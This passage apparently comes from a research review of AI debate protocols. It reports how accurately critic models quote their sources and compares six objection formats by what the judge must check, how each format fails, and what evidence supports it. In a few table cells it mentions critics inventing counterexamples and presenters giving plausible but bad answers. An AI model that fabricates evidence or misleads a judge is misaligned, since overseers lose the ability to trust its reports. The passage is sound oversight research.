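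Only 320 of the critics' 519 quotations (61.6%) appeared word for word in the papers, compared with 78.2% for the single model. The researchers think the critics were combining several passages into one paraphrase. A judge still can't use a quotation as evidence without finding it in the source. A program could search for each quotation automatically and return any it can't find.

Some limitations had no witness in the paper at all. Of those that every method missed, 42% required knowledge of later work.

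### Comparing the formats

The table compares six formats for an objection. Khan and colleagues came closest to testing two formats against each other, by running debates with and without verified quotations. An asterisk marks a format that none of these studies compared directly with another.

| Format | What the judge must check | Who carries the burden | How it fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
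| Bare assertion: "the support is insufficient" | The whole argument | The judge, since the critic has supplied nothing to check | It fits any argument, and a weak judge may defer to it or ignore it | Khan and colleagues' comparison of debates with and without quotations |
| Request for support:* "why does this follow?" | The presenter's answer | The presenter | The critic can ask forever, and the presenter can give a plausible but bad answer | Rules for dialogue games, but no detection or false-alarm rates |
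| Named missing item:* an uncovered case or an unsupported step | That the conclusion needs the item and the argument lacks it | The critic to name it, then the presenter to supply it or show where it is | Nobody thinks of the item, or the item is trivial | Marro and colleagues give no separate rate for obscurity claims; 40.3% of concerns in *Tree-of-Concerns* matched known limitations, but many were of other kinds |
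| Counterexample:* every subclaim holds and the conclusion fails | That the case is possible and has both properties | The critic | None exists if the conclusion is necessarily true, the critic may invent one, or the judge may not check it | Elasky and colleagues found gains in three of five pairings, but critics could also object in other ways |
| Quoted omitted passage | That the quotation is genuine, in context and relevant | The critic | Evidence that doesn't exist can't be quoted, and the critic may miss the key passage | Judges of debates about hidden stories did better when debaters could quote the text |
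| Quoted inconsistent answer:* the presenter gave two conflicting replies | That both replies are genuine and can't both be true | The critic to quote them, then the presenter to reconcile them | A presenter can be consistently wrong, or may only have changed the wording | Barnes and Christiano's examples of cross-examination, but no success rates |
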